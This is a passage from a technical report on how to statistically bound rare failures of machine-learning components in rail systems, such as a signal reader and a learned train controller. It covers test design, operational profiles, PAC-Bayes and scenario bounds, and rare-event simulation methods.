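In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A network that misses 10% of images then misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Much weaker dependence also invalidates the calculation. Suppose glare ruins all 12 images in one approach out of a hundred, and the network misses about 9% of images in the other approaches. The average is still 10% per image, but the system misses at least 1% of signs, or 50 times the target. The system can meet the target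 only if such glare occurs in fewer than one approach in 5,000.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements and that engineers must not use it to verify them. Pai also requires the complete system to meet the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and wants it tested with realistic, correlated images. This requirement matters more than the limit of 0.1 per image, which is a reasonable design goal, because a network can meet that limit and still leave the system far from its target.

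Testing whole approaches avoids the problem and bounds the failure that matters, for a similar effort. Under the exact rule, supporting the target at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. At the 99.9% confidence that Pai uses for the images, it takes about 34,500. That is only about 30% more than the 26,393 images, which would also have to come from about as many separate approaches to be independent.

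Stricter targets make it more tempting to count images rather than approaches. If the signal reader also used 12 images and needed 6 detections, and if the images were independent, a miss rate of 3.9% per image would meet a target of 10⁻⁷. A tester could show that rate at 95% confidence with 76 images and no misses. Without the independence assumption, the tester would have to count approaches, and would need 30 million of them to show that the reader meets the same target.

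### Using one test set again and again

The hypothetical fleet would need 41 years to collect a test set of 30 million approaches, so developers would want to use the recordings to test more than one version of the reader. But Langford's bound holds only if they choose the network without knowledge of the test examples. If they try several versions on the same recordings and keep the one that passes, the usual 95% confidence level no longer applies.

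If the developers fix all N versions in advance, the tester can correct for this by dividing δ by N, and the zero-failure rule becomes n = ln(N/δ) / p. Ten versions of the signal reader would need 53 million failure-free signals, and a thousand would need 99 million. The same correction is valid if the developers hear only "passed" or "failed" after each attempt and stop at the first pass. After three failures, they have learned from the recordings only that three versions failed, so their choice of the fourth cannot depend on particular images.

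The correction stops working once the developers see which signals the reader missed. They can add those images to the training data, and the next version may pass because it has memorised them. It might still miss similar signals elsewhere, so the developers need a new test set.

Kaindl and Kramer's proposed process could run into this difficulty. They suggest training a network, determining its error bound and, if the bound is too high, training again with more data, especially unusual cases and near misses. They warn that the added cases may make the training data differ from conditions in service. An assessor should also ask whether each round used fresh test data and, if not, who saw the earlier results.

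### When the labels are wrong more often than the network

Every test compares the network's answers with labels, and the labels contain mistakes. Suppose the people who label the signal reader's recordings make one mistake in 10,000 approaches. A test of 30 million approaches then contains about 3,000 wrong labels, while a reader exactly at its failure limit would miss only three signals.

Some of these mistakes make the reader look worse than it is. If a clear signal is labelled as stop, the reader's correct answer counts as a miss. Staff can correct these mistakes by rechecking every case where the reader and the label disagree, which is tedious but manageable for 3,000 cases.

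A labelling mistake that hides a real miss is harder to find, because the labeller and the reader agree. If their errors were unrelated, this would hide only about one miss in 10,000. But low sun affects both, so the signals that the reader misses are probably the ones that labellers overlook most often. Checking a random sample of a few thousand labels would not show how often this happens, because the sample would probably contain none of these cases.

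Labels taken from the interlocking's records would avoid the shared weakness, but engineers would still have to match each record to the right signal at the right moment. If they mismatched one record in a million, the test would contain about 30 wrong labels, ten times the number of misses expected from a reader whose failure rate is at its limit.

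## When do the tests cover the conditions of operation?

If the mix of conditions in the test differs from the mix in service, the bound is not valid, even with correct labels and a large test set. Engineers therefore need the probability of each condition as well as a list of conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-4o, a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine-tenths of their questions of the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

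### What a narrow domain provides

A railway can measure much of its profile. The timetable and the interlocking's records show how often trains approach each signal at stop. The date, the time and the direction of the track give the sun's position relative to the track, and weather stations record snow and fog. Engineers can also list every signal on the signal reader's lines and test the reader on each one. If there are 500 signals, the fleet meets each one at stop about 1,460 times a year on average. For most approaches, the interlocking's records can supply the correct reading automatically.

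Human train drivers also depend on working in a narrow domain. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British railway industry. Two said that a car driver reacts to signals as they appear, whereas a train driver must know in advance where they are. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A map of signal positions could give the signal reader similar knowledge. The train could then brake whenever the camera finds no signal where the map shows one, although this would not help if the signal reader mistook red for green.

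### What it leaves open

A list of signals does not cover all the ways one signal can look. Snow can stick to the lens, glare can wash out the lamp, and a damaged signal may be dim or tilted. Engineering work on the line brings temporary signals, scaffolding and floodlights.

These conditions can also occur together. Ten conditions that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 30,000 times would take about 31 million approaches. To avoid this, Hunter and colleagues prefer to list requirements such as "operation within rain" and "operation within dark" separately. That keeps the list short, but a reader that works in rain and works in darkness may still fail when it is both raining and dark.

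### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, consider accuracy on a test set weak evidence of reliability. The test set rarely matches the operational profile, it contains a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and it does not show whether a small change to an image would change the answer. They propose dividing the input space into small cells and calculating

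failure probability = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate on inputs from that cell.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method and tried it on the red and green points of the Siemens competition. They work in four steps:

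1. They estimate from the data how close together two points of different colours can lie, which gives 0.004013, and make the cells slightly narrower than that. Each cell should then have only one right answer. The square divides into 250 × 250 cells.
2. They estimate Opᵢ by placing a smooth hump over each data point and adding up the humps (kernel density estimation).
3. They draw random points in each cell and count how often the network gives the wrong answer. Data points in the cell determine the right answer. If the cell is empty, they use the network's own majority answer instead. If it contains both colours, they set its error rate to 1.
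4. They multiply and add, then include a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

The table shows their results for the competition data and two other artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by profile | Upper bound, 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens competition | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
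| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

On the competition data, weighting raises the error from 0.30% to 0.49% because many points lie near the boundary between the colours, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

The bounds look too low. If the test points follow the profile, the test error and the weighted error estimate the same quantity, yet the test error is above the bound on all three datasets. The empty cells may explain much of the gap. The method takes the network's majority answer as correct in these cells, so it treats a cell where the network is consistently wrong as almost free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one. Dong and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that the networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. They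 concede that using the majority answer is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions.

The margin in the last step is tiny because Dong and colleagues assume that the errors in all the estimates are independent, so they almost cancel out over thousands of cells. They admit that this assumption is hard to justify. Their calculation also seems to contain a slip. The bound for the competition data matches their formula only if the variance they print, 0.000004, is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9%.

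Images have too many possible cells to list. In one case study, each image from a simulated underwater vehicle contains 196,608 numbers, so splitting the range of each number in two would give 2 to the power of 196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then test the main network on slight variations of randomly selected images and take a weighted average of the results. The calculation accounts for random variation in which images they selected, but not for errors in the estimated profile or in the estimated error rate around each image.

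The method would be useful for checking that small changes to an image do not make the signal reader miss a signal. But a thousand variations of one recorded approach all show the same signal in the same weather, so they cannot replace approaches in conditions that nobody recorded. Dong and colleagues list several open problems, including how to learn the profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data and how to determine the right answer for unlabelled inputs.

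### Drawing images until every class has appeared

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) derive classes of images from the structure of the network. They approximate each layer by a smooth function. Two images that the network recognises as obstacles belong to the same class if gradual changes can turn one into the other without altering the network's output along the way. The testers then draw random images from a large database until every known class has appeared.

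Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who needs one of each kind of coupon. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws needed is

E = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx

If N classes are equally likely, seeing all of them takes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws on average. For 1,000 classes, the average is about 7,500 draws, and a 95% chance of seeing them all requires about 9,900.

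Rare classes make the collection much slower. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) work through an example with invented probabilities in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two groups of correctly classified images each make up 48% of the total, and 330 classes of errors share the remaining 4%. It takes 52,617 draws on average to see every group and error class at least once. In their simulations 90,000 draws were always enough, so they plan five batches of that size, or 450,000 images. They calculate that a plain random test would need about 368,000 images.

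The extra images do not give a noticeably better bound. In the example, missed obstacles make up 2% of all images, and the five batches give an upper bound of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence. Treating the same 450,000 images as one plain random sample would give about 2.06%. Peleska and colleagues accept the larger test because covering all the classes makes it easier to argue that the tests have exercised the whole network.

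Gleirscher and colleagues considered plain random testing unsuitable for small error probabilities because it needs so many samples, and called the coupon-collector test a more promising alternative. But the list of classes may lack one that the network always gets wrong. If this hidden class has probability p, the zero-failure rule requires about 3/p draws to rule it out at 95% confidence, no matter how few draws the known classes need. Collecting all 1,000 known classes takes 7,500 draws on average, and a hidden class could still have a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ after that many. The signal reader would again need 30 million draws.

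Peleska and colleagues conclude that any class missing from their 450,000 images has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The conclusion is sound, since a class with that probability would be absent from all the images only about 1% of the time. They can neglect such a class because their train combines several networks, each of which may miss about 4% of obstacles. For the signal reader, however, 10⁻⁵ is 100 times the limit.

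Classes based on the network's output are also weak because the right answer may vary within a class even though the network's answer does not, so a correct answer on one image does not show that the rest are correct. Neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, gives no failure probability either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises structural coverage measures for ignoring that AI draws statistical inferences. Such measures can reveal gaps in a test set, but they do not shorten the test needed for a bound.

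### Testing rare conditions more often

In a stratified test, engineers choose how many tests to run in each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. Suppose they test an early version of the signal reader 10,000 times in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Share of approaches in service | Tests | Misses | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
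| Falling snow | 0.9% | 10,000 | 20 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun behind the signal | 0.1% | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The estimated miss rate in service is the sum of the last column, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. The test produced 320 misses and shows that low sun causes more than half of the risk. If the engineers had instead taken 30,000 approaches from normal service, only about 270 would have been in snow and 30 in low sun, and the whole sample would have included one or two misses.

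The stratified test is much less useful for a bound. One way to calculate the bound is to divide the 5% doubt equally among the three conditions, find an upper limit on the miss rate in each, and add the limits, weighted by each condition's share of service. This gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary conditions account for 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of that, although the reader missed nothing in them, because they make up 99% of service but had only 10,000 tests. A plain test of 30,000 approaches with one miss would give a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

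If the reader passes every test in every condition, the 95% upper bound is

3 × the largest value of (share of service / number of tests)

This bound is lowest when engineers test each condition in proportion to its share of operation, and it then equals the plain zero-failure bound. Testing rare conditions more often than that can therefore lower the bound only with an extra assumption about where the misses occur.

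For example, engineers might assume that the signal reader is at least 100 times less likely to miss a signal in ordinary conditions than in snow or low sun. They would then need about 600,000 failure-free approaches, all in the difficult conditions, instead of 30 million. But the fleet makes only 7,300 such approaches a year, so collecting them in normal service would take 82 years. The railway would have to seek out the conditions, perhaps by running test trains towards the setting sun. It would also need evidence for the factor of 100, and collecting it in ordinary conditions could take as long as the original test.

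### Errors in the profile

The shares are also estimates. If engineers based the 0.1% share for low sun on 3 cases in a log of 3,000 approaches, its 95% upper limit would be 0.26%. Low sun would then contribute up to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimated miss rate instead of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. A cautious bound multiplies the upper limit on each share by the upper limit on the miss rate in that condition, and the 5% allowed chance of error has to cover both kinds of limit. A longer log helps, but a year's log covers only one winter, so the share for snow may be wrong even with 730,000 approaches.

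Conditions missing from the log are a greater problem. If none of the 730,000 approaches includes a certain condition, the zero-failure rule only bounds its share of approaches at 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the reader always misses signals in that condition, its overall miss rate could be 41 times the limit. Measuring the profile precisely enough by counting would take as long as testing the reader.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, allows for this uncertainty by giving each condition a range of probabilities. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which a condition that occurs m times in M demands has a probability between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). The assessor chooses s, the weight given to prior belief. With s = 2, a condition that never appears in the fleet's one-year log has a probability between zero and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

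The record of failures may also be incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who knows that two failures occurred but not which of two types they were. The assessor calculates the confidence for each possible split (none and two, one and one, two and none) and uses the lowest. A railway could do the same if it did not know whether each of two misses had happened in snow or clear weather.

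### Averages that hide consistent failure

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, object that purely statistical measures may overlook rare situations in which a network consistently performs poorly. They propose a method called SACRED, motivated by a hypothetical driverless Berlin S-Bahn. Engineers model the operating area, identify hazards, and check them by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports. They then rank the hazards, plan how to handle failures, compare the design with available technology, and set out the conditions in which the system can run safely. The paper does not report a trial of these seven steps.

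The objection is strongest when the limit is loose. A network allowed to miss 4% of obstacles could miss every obstacle in snow and still meet its limit if snow accounts for 1% of encounters. The signal reader's limit is much stricter, since a situation in which it always fails can make up at most one approach in ten million. But suppose one approach in a million is to a particular signal half hidden by a bridge, and the reader misses it one time in ten. The fleet average can still be 10⁻⁷, while every train that approaches this signal when it shows stop has a 10% chance of running past it.

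Consistent failures are easy to find once someone tests the right situation. If the reader misses half of all signals in low sun, it has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten independent approaches in low sun without a miss. A railway could therefore set a limit for each listed condition as well as for the average. Demonstrating a limit of one miss in a thousand takes 3,000 failure-free approaches per condition, or 60,000 for 20 conditions, which is far fewer than 30 million. Stratified testing suits this purpose well, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed, so the interviews and incident reports are valuable even though they produce no failure rate.

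### When the line, the camera or the season changes

Suppose the signal reader passes its test of 30 million approaches, of which 300,000 (1%) were in snow. The railway then moves the trains to a mountain line where 5% of approaches are in snow. The formula for stratified tests gives an upper bound of 3 × 0.05 / 300,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the limit, although the reader has not missed a signal. Restoring the original bound would take another 1.2 million failure-free approaches in snow, or 33 years on the new line.

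A new type of signal causes a bigger jump in the bound because the old tests contain no examples of it. If it accounts for 0.2% of approaches, the bound on the overall miss rate cannot be lower than 0.2% until someone tests the controller on it.

A new camera changes every image. The railway could fit the old and new cameras to the same trains and compare the reader's answers. A million independent approaches without a disagreement would bound the rate of new misses at 3 × 10⁻⁶, still 30 times the reader's limit. To claim a lower rate, the railway would need an argument that the two cameras produce equivalent images. Retraining the network raises a similar question about how much of the old evidence still applies.

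The operational profile changes with the seasons even if the railway changes nothing. A test that runs from April to September may include no running in snow, and extending it through one mild winter would add little.

Monitoring can detect some of these changes. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimated profile with data collected in service and adding a detector for sudden shifts. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses the updated profile to estimate risk. It assigns a condition that has passed t tests an average failure probability of 1/(t + 2), then weights this by the condition's share of service. For the mountain line, the total risk roughly triples, from 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. The engineers can then test until the risk returns to its former level, lower it gradually with a fixed number of tests, or combine the two.

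Monitoring works best for common conditions. If the share of approaches made in snow rises from 1% to 5%, the fleet's average number of snow approaches per day rises from 20 to 100, which staff would notice within one winter. But the fleet meets a condition with a share of 10⁻⁶ less than once a year, so that share could double without anyone noticing for many years. If the reader always fails in that condition, its miss rate is ten times the limit even before the share doubles.

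The railway can also remove a difficult condition from the operational domain, for example by having a driver take over in snow. Some conditions are easy to recognise. Gleirscher and colleagues note that a sensor can detect fog when successive images are identical and contain no discernible shapes. But detection must be reliable. If the system fails to detect snow in one of every thousand snowy approaches, and snow makes up 1% of all approaches, the signal reader still operates in snow in one approach in 100,000. It could miss at most one in a hundred of the signals on those approaches, even if it missed none in any other condition.

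## How are rare failures of a controller bounded over a whole journey?

The signal reader only reports signals, so testers can count each approach to a stop signal as a separate trial. A controller that drives the train affects its own later inputs. If it brakes too late for one curve, it reaches the next one too fast and has to act at a speed that may never have occurred in its training data.

### Why a single decision is not a trial

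Suppose a learned controller takes the signal reader's output and adjusts the motors and brakes ten times a second. A two-hour journey then contains 72,000 decisions. Engineers could measure how far the controller's commands differ from those of human drivers on recorded journeys, but only in situations the drivers got into, and the controller's own errors will take it into others. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that the expected cost of a controller trained by imitation grows with the square of the number of decisions, because errors compound.

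Seo's own analysis concerns robots in which a network chooses a target position and a conventional control loop turns it into motor force. The loop has a stiffness α, which sets how hard it pulls towards the target, and a damping β, which sets how strongly it resists motion. In the simplest case, random errors of strength σ² in the network's commands produce a position error with variance

σ²α / (2β)

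Suppose one network has 20% less error variance on recorded data than another, but runs in a control loop that is twice as stiff. With equal damping, the variance of its robot's position is 60% higher, so someone who compared the networks only on recorded data would choose the wrong one.

Seo also bounds the probability that the robot strays more than a distance r from its intended path at any point in T decisions. For a single joint, the bound is

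2(T + 1) × exp(−r² / (2ΓL))

where L is the mean squared error of the network's commands, including an allowance for limited validation data, and Γ measures how much the loop amplifies those errors. For 72,000 decisions and a probability of 10⁻⁷, r has to be about 7.5 times √(ΓL). That looks easy to achieve, but the formula assumes that errors at different moments are independent, average out to zero and are no more likely to be large than normally distributed ones. Seo concedes that lasting errors need a larger allowance. When the signal reader misses a stop signal, the error lasts for the whole approach, and an allowance for random noise would hardly cover it.

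Testers can avoid these assumptions by treating a whole run, or episode, as one trial, which fails if the hazard occurs at any point. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that plan the movements of four simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a robot arm, running each network for 3,000 independent episodes of up to 100 decisions. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0248 on an average over these episodes. Counting 300,000 decisions as separate trials would have cut the margin to 0.0025 without justification.

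### From a journey to an hour

As with failures on demand, the hourly hazard rate is the number of episodes per hour multiplied by the probability of failure per episode. If an episode is a two-hour journey, a controller with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour may fail on at most one journey in 5 million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 15 million failure-free journeys, or 30 million hours. If an episode is a two-minute metro run between stations, the limit is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per run, and the test takes 900 million failure-free runs, which is also 30 million hours. Either test would take the invented fleet 41 years.

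Shorter episodes therefore don't save running time, and they can hide failures. Brakes heat up over a journey, and a controller may carry information from one station to the next. If every simulated run starts with cold brakes and an empty memory, the test will miss failures that occur only late in the day. Engineers can cut a journey into pieces only if the pieces start from the same mix of states as in service and what happens in one does not affect the next.

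### PAC-Bayes bounds for controllers

A team with few episodes may want to use the same ones to choose a controller and to bound its failures. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow this for controllers as they do for classifiers. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots that steer by depth cameras. They use the word "environment" for everything outside the controller that affects a run. For a train, that would include the signals, the load, the weather and the state of the rails. The method has five steps:

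1. Before looking at any data, the engineers choose a prior P₀, which gives each possible controller a probability.
2. They draw N environments independently from the conditions in service.
3. They run controllers through whole episodes in these environments and give each run a cost between 0 and 1. If only failures matter, a failure costs 1 and anything else costs 0.
4. They choose new probabilities P that favour controllers with low costs but stay close to P₀.
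5. In service, the robot uses a controller drawn at random from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost in service ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. The bound increases with KL to account for using the data to choose P. If P₀ gives 100 controllers equal probability and P gives all its probability to one of them, KL is ln(100), or about 4.6. The term with δ allows for an unlucky sample of environments. In step 4 the engineers look for the P that minimizes the right-hand side.

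Majumdar and colleagues then calculate the final figure with a tighter version of the inequality. For controllers that never failed in the N environments, it comes to about

(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

At 95% confidence, establishing a limit of 10⁻⁷ would take 130 million failure-free episodes even if P were the same as P₀, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure rule. Picking one controller out of 100 would raise the 130 million to 178 million.

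Using 1,000 simulated environments, the method certified that a small drone would avoid collisions in at least 88.6% of new environments on average. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This result is consistent with the bound but only weak evidence for it, since two failures in 20 flights give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the failure rate.

The guarantee applies to environments like those in the sample. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for service conditions that differ from the sample by a limited amount. The basic form of this version cannot certify a failure rate below 37%, even for a controller that never fails.

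### What recent papers certify

A railway would probably install one controller on every train and not draw a new one for each journey. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use an inequality that holds for a single controller θ, drawn once from the learned distribution Q:

true cost ≤ measured cost + (1/λ) ln(dQ/dP(θ)) + (1/λ) ln(1/δ) + λC²/(8S)

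Here P is the prior, S is the number of sampled disturbance sequences and C is the highest possible cost. The logarithm of dQ/dP(θ) measures how much the data have increased this controller's weight relative to the prior. The engineers choose λ in advance. A larger λ reduces the two middle terms and increases the last one.

Boroujeni and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots passing through a narrow valley, with costs scaled between 0 and 1. For 32 sequences at 90% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.19 with their choice of λ, while the actual costs on new data were 0.07 to 0.09. When they calculated the bounds directly, the bounds were above 1, and therefore useless, for up to 128 sequences. The bounds fell below 1 when they used part of the data to learn a better prior and the rest to calculate the bound.

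The method's controllers had a collision rate below 1% on 500 new starting positions, compared with about 5% for controllers trained only to do well on the 32 sequences. The bound applies to an average cost that combines collisions with control effort and distance from the target, not to these measured collision rates.

Scaling the cost makes a disastrous run look little worse than a bad one. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a bound for costs that have no upper limit. On a simulated mobile robot, the paper's method chose among 100 controllers after ten runs with each, and its average cost was within 2% of the best possible. The bound was very loose and became informative only for a simple stable system with one state variable. Even there, with 10,000 runs per controller, the bound added at least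 0.39 for limited data to a cost of at least 1.

Long journeys make such bounds worse if disturbances can grow. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound for linear systems. In that bound, the largest permitted λ is inversely proportional to ρ²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and ρ limits how much a disturbance can grow in one step. If ρ is 1.1, a run of 100 steps reduces the permitted λ by a factor of 190 million and increases the penalty for choosing a controller by the same factor.

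| Source | Simulated system | Episodes | What the bound certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Ground robot among obstacles | 1,000 | Collisions in at most 12.1% of runs |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 | Failed grasps in at most 29.4% of attempts |
| Boroujeni and colleagues | Two robots in a narrow valley | As few as 4 | Average scaled cost below 1 |
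| Clement and colleagues | Robot arm reaching into a shelf | 3,000 per network | At least 94.3% of the network's plans used |
| Luo and colleagues | Stable system with one state variable | Up to 10,000 per controller | Average cost |

The certified collision rates are about a million times the signal reader's limit. Clement and colleagues come closer, but their bounds cover how often the controller uses the network's plans and how its costs compare with those of a slower conventional planner. On their own, the networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes. With a conventional check that replaces unacceptable plans, none broke a constraint in 3,000 episodes, so the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻³ failures per episode. If an episode's 100 decisions took ten seconds, that bound would be 0.36 failures per hour.

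As with image networks, such bounds seem more useful for training a controller than for approving one.

### Designs that satisfy every sampled scenario

Many conventional controllers have only a few adjustable numbers. For these, engineers can use the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s. They draw N scenarios at random from the conditions in service and choose the best design that works in all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that it fails in a new scenario is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

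Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, for i from 0 to d − 1

The left-hand side is the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N trials. The design therefore needs as many scenarios as a plain test in which d − 1 failures occur. At 95% confidence, it needs 3.0/ε scenarios for one adjustable number, 4.7/ε for two and 17/ε for eleven.

For example, a controller might start braking at a distance a + b × v² before a stop signal, where v is the train's speed. In each scenario, a simulator or a test run gives the stopping distance for a particular speed, load and rail condition. The engineers choose the a and b that give the shortest average braking distance while stopping the train in time in every scenario. With about 4,740 scenarios, they can claim that the distance will be too short in at most one new approach in a thousand. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ would require 47 million scenarios, which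 is as many approaches as the invented fleet makes in 65 years.

The formula requires a convex problem, meaning that if two designs both work in a scenario, any mixture of them works too. This holds for a and b but not for the weights of a neural network. Even if it did, a network with a million weights would need about 10¹³ scenarios for a limit of 10⁻⁷. Engineers could still use the formula to set a few parameters outside a trained network, such as a braking margin, if they fix the weights beforehand and the remaining problem is convex.

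### Importance sampling

Simulation can produce episodes much faster than a fleet can, but 10⁻⁷ is a demanding target for it as well. The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true probability. To reach a relative error r, plain simulation needs

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For p = 10⁻⁷ and r = 10%, that is about a billion runs, of which about 100 would end in failure.

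Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure less weight in return:

estimated probability = (1/n) × Σ 1(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here 1(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, f(xᵢ) is the probability of the run's conditions in service, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation.

Suppose a learned controller lets a train overrun stop signals only when the rails are extremely slippery. Rails are this slippery on one approach in 100,000, and the train then overruns one time in 100, so the probability of an overrun is 10⁻⁷ per approach. If the engineers simulate only these slippery approaches, they weight each overrun by 10⁻⁵, and 9,900 runs give a relative error of 10%.

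Importance sampling requires knowing where the failures are, however. Like stratified tests, it can give a precise estimate for known dangers without bounding the rest. Suppose a fault also makes the controller overrun on ordinary rails once in ten million approaches. The true probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, but a simulation of slippery rails alone still gives 10⁻⁷. Adding 1,100 runs on ordinary rails would hardly help, because the chance of seeing the fault in them is about one in 9,000. If it did appear, that one overrun would raise the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴. The calculated relative error doesn't account for a missed fault, because it comes from the same runs.

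### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The engineers define a score that rises as the train gets closer to failure, such as how far beyond the signal it would stop if it braked fully now. They set levels of this score so that a run that reaches one level has about one chance in ten of reaching the next. With seven such levels, the last being the failure itself, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁷.

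In the first round the engineers simulate n approaches and save the state of each one that reaches the first level. In the second round they start n new runs from randomly chosen saved states and save those that reach the second level. They repeat this up to the seventh level and multiply the seven success fractions. In the ideal case,

(relative error)² ≈ 7 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n) = 63/n

A relative error of 10% takes 6,300 runs per level, or about 44,000 in total, compared with a billion for plain simulation.

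The ideal case assumes that the runs at each level are independent and that every saved state has the same chance of reaching the next level. In practice, most runs in the last round may descend from a few runs in the first, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent runs would. The method also needs randomness after each restart. If the simulator sets the weather, load and rail condition at the start and everything else follows from them, every copy will repeat the run it came from. Engineers then have to vary the starting conditions slightly and keep only the variations that still reach the current level.

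The score must also rise gradually before a failure. Braking on slippery rails suits the method because the train can come close to overrunning without doing so. If a network confidently mistakes a red signal for a green one, the score does not rise beforehand. Suppose this error has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸ and causes nine-tenths of overruns, while slippery rails cause the rest. The chance that at least one of the 44,000 runs contains the error is about 0.4%, so splitting would almost always give an estimate near 10⁻⁸, with a small apparent error, although the true probability of an overrun is 10⁻⁷.

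### The simulator's own error

Both methods estimate how often the simulated train fails. When failures are rare, small errors in the simulator can change this estimate greatly. Suppose simulated stopping distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the controller allows 52 metres more than the average. The simulated train then overruns about once in ten million stops. If the real standard deviation is 12 metres, the real train overruns more than 70 times as often.

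Several hundred measured stops would be enough to detect an error of that size, but not to check whether the normal distribution still holds five standard deviations from the average, where the overruns occur.

Roboticists have developed ways to correct a simulator with a small number of real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenarios both in simulation and on a real robot, and many more in simulation only. Their estimate is

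average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenarios

The second part corrects the simulator's bias, and the confidence interval allows for the small number of pairs. In one experiment, a robot arm picked up household objects and received a score between 0 and 1 for each. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The researchers would have needed over 25% more real trials to get the same precision without simulation.

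The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In that experiment the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another it was about zero, so no number of simulations helped. Even with a moderate correlation, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a similar correction and gives about nine-tenths of the permitted error probability to the paired trials.

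This works for average scores, but it does not help with very rare failures. For these, the relation between simulation and track is

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure that the simulator does not reproduce)

Suppose splitting gives a simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁷. The railway then simulates each of the 730,000 approaches that the fleet makes in a year, and none of the real approaches fails. The 95% upper bound on the last term is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound on real failures is 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure rule gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ from the same approaches without simulation. Reducing the bound on the last term to 10⁻⁷ would take 41 years.

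A simulator's mix of conditions can also differ from the mix in service. Badithela and colleagues note this as a weakness of importance-sampling safety claims for self-driving cars.

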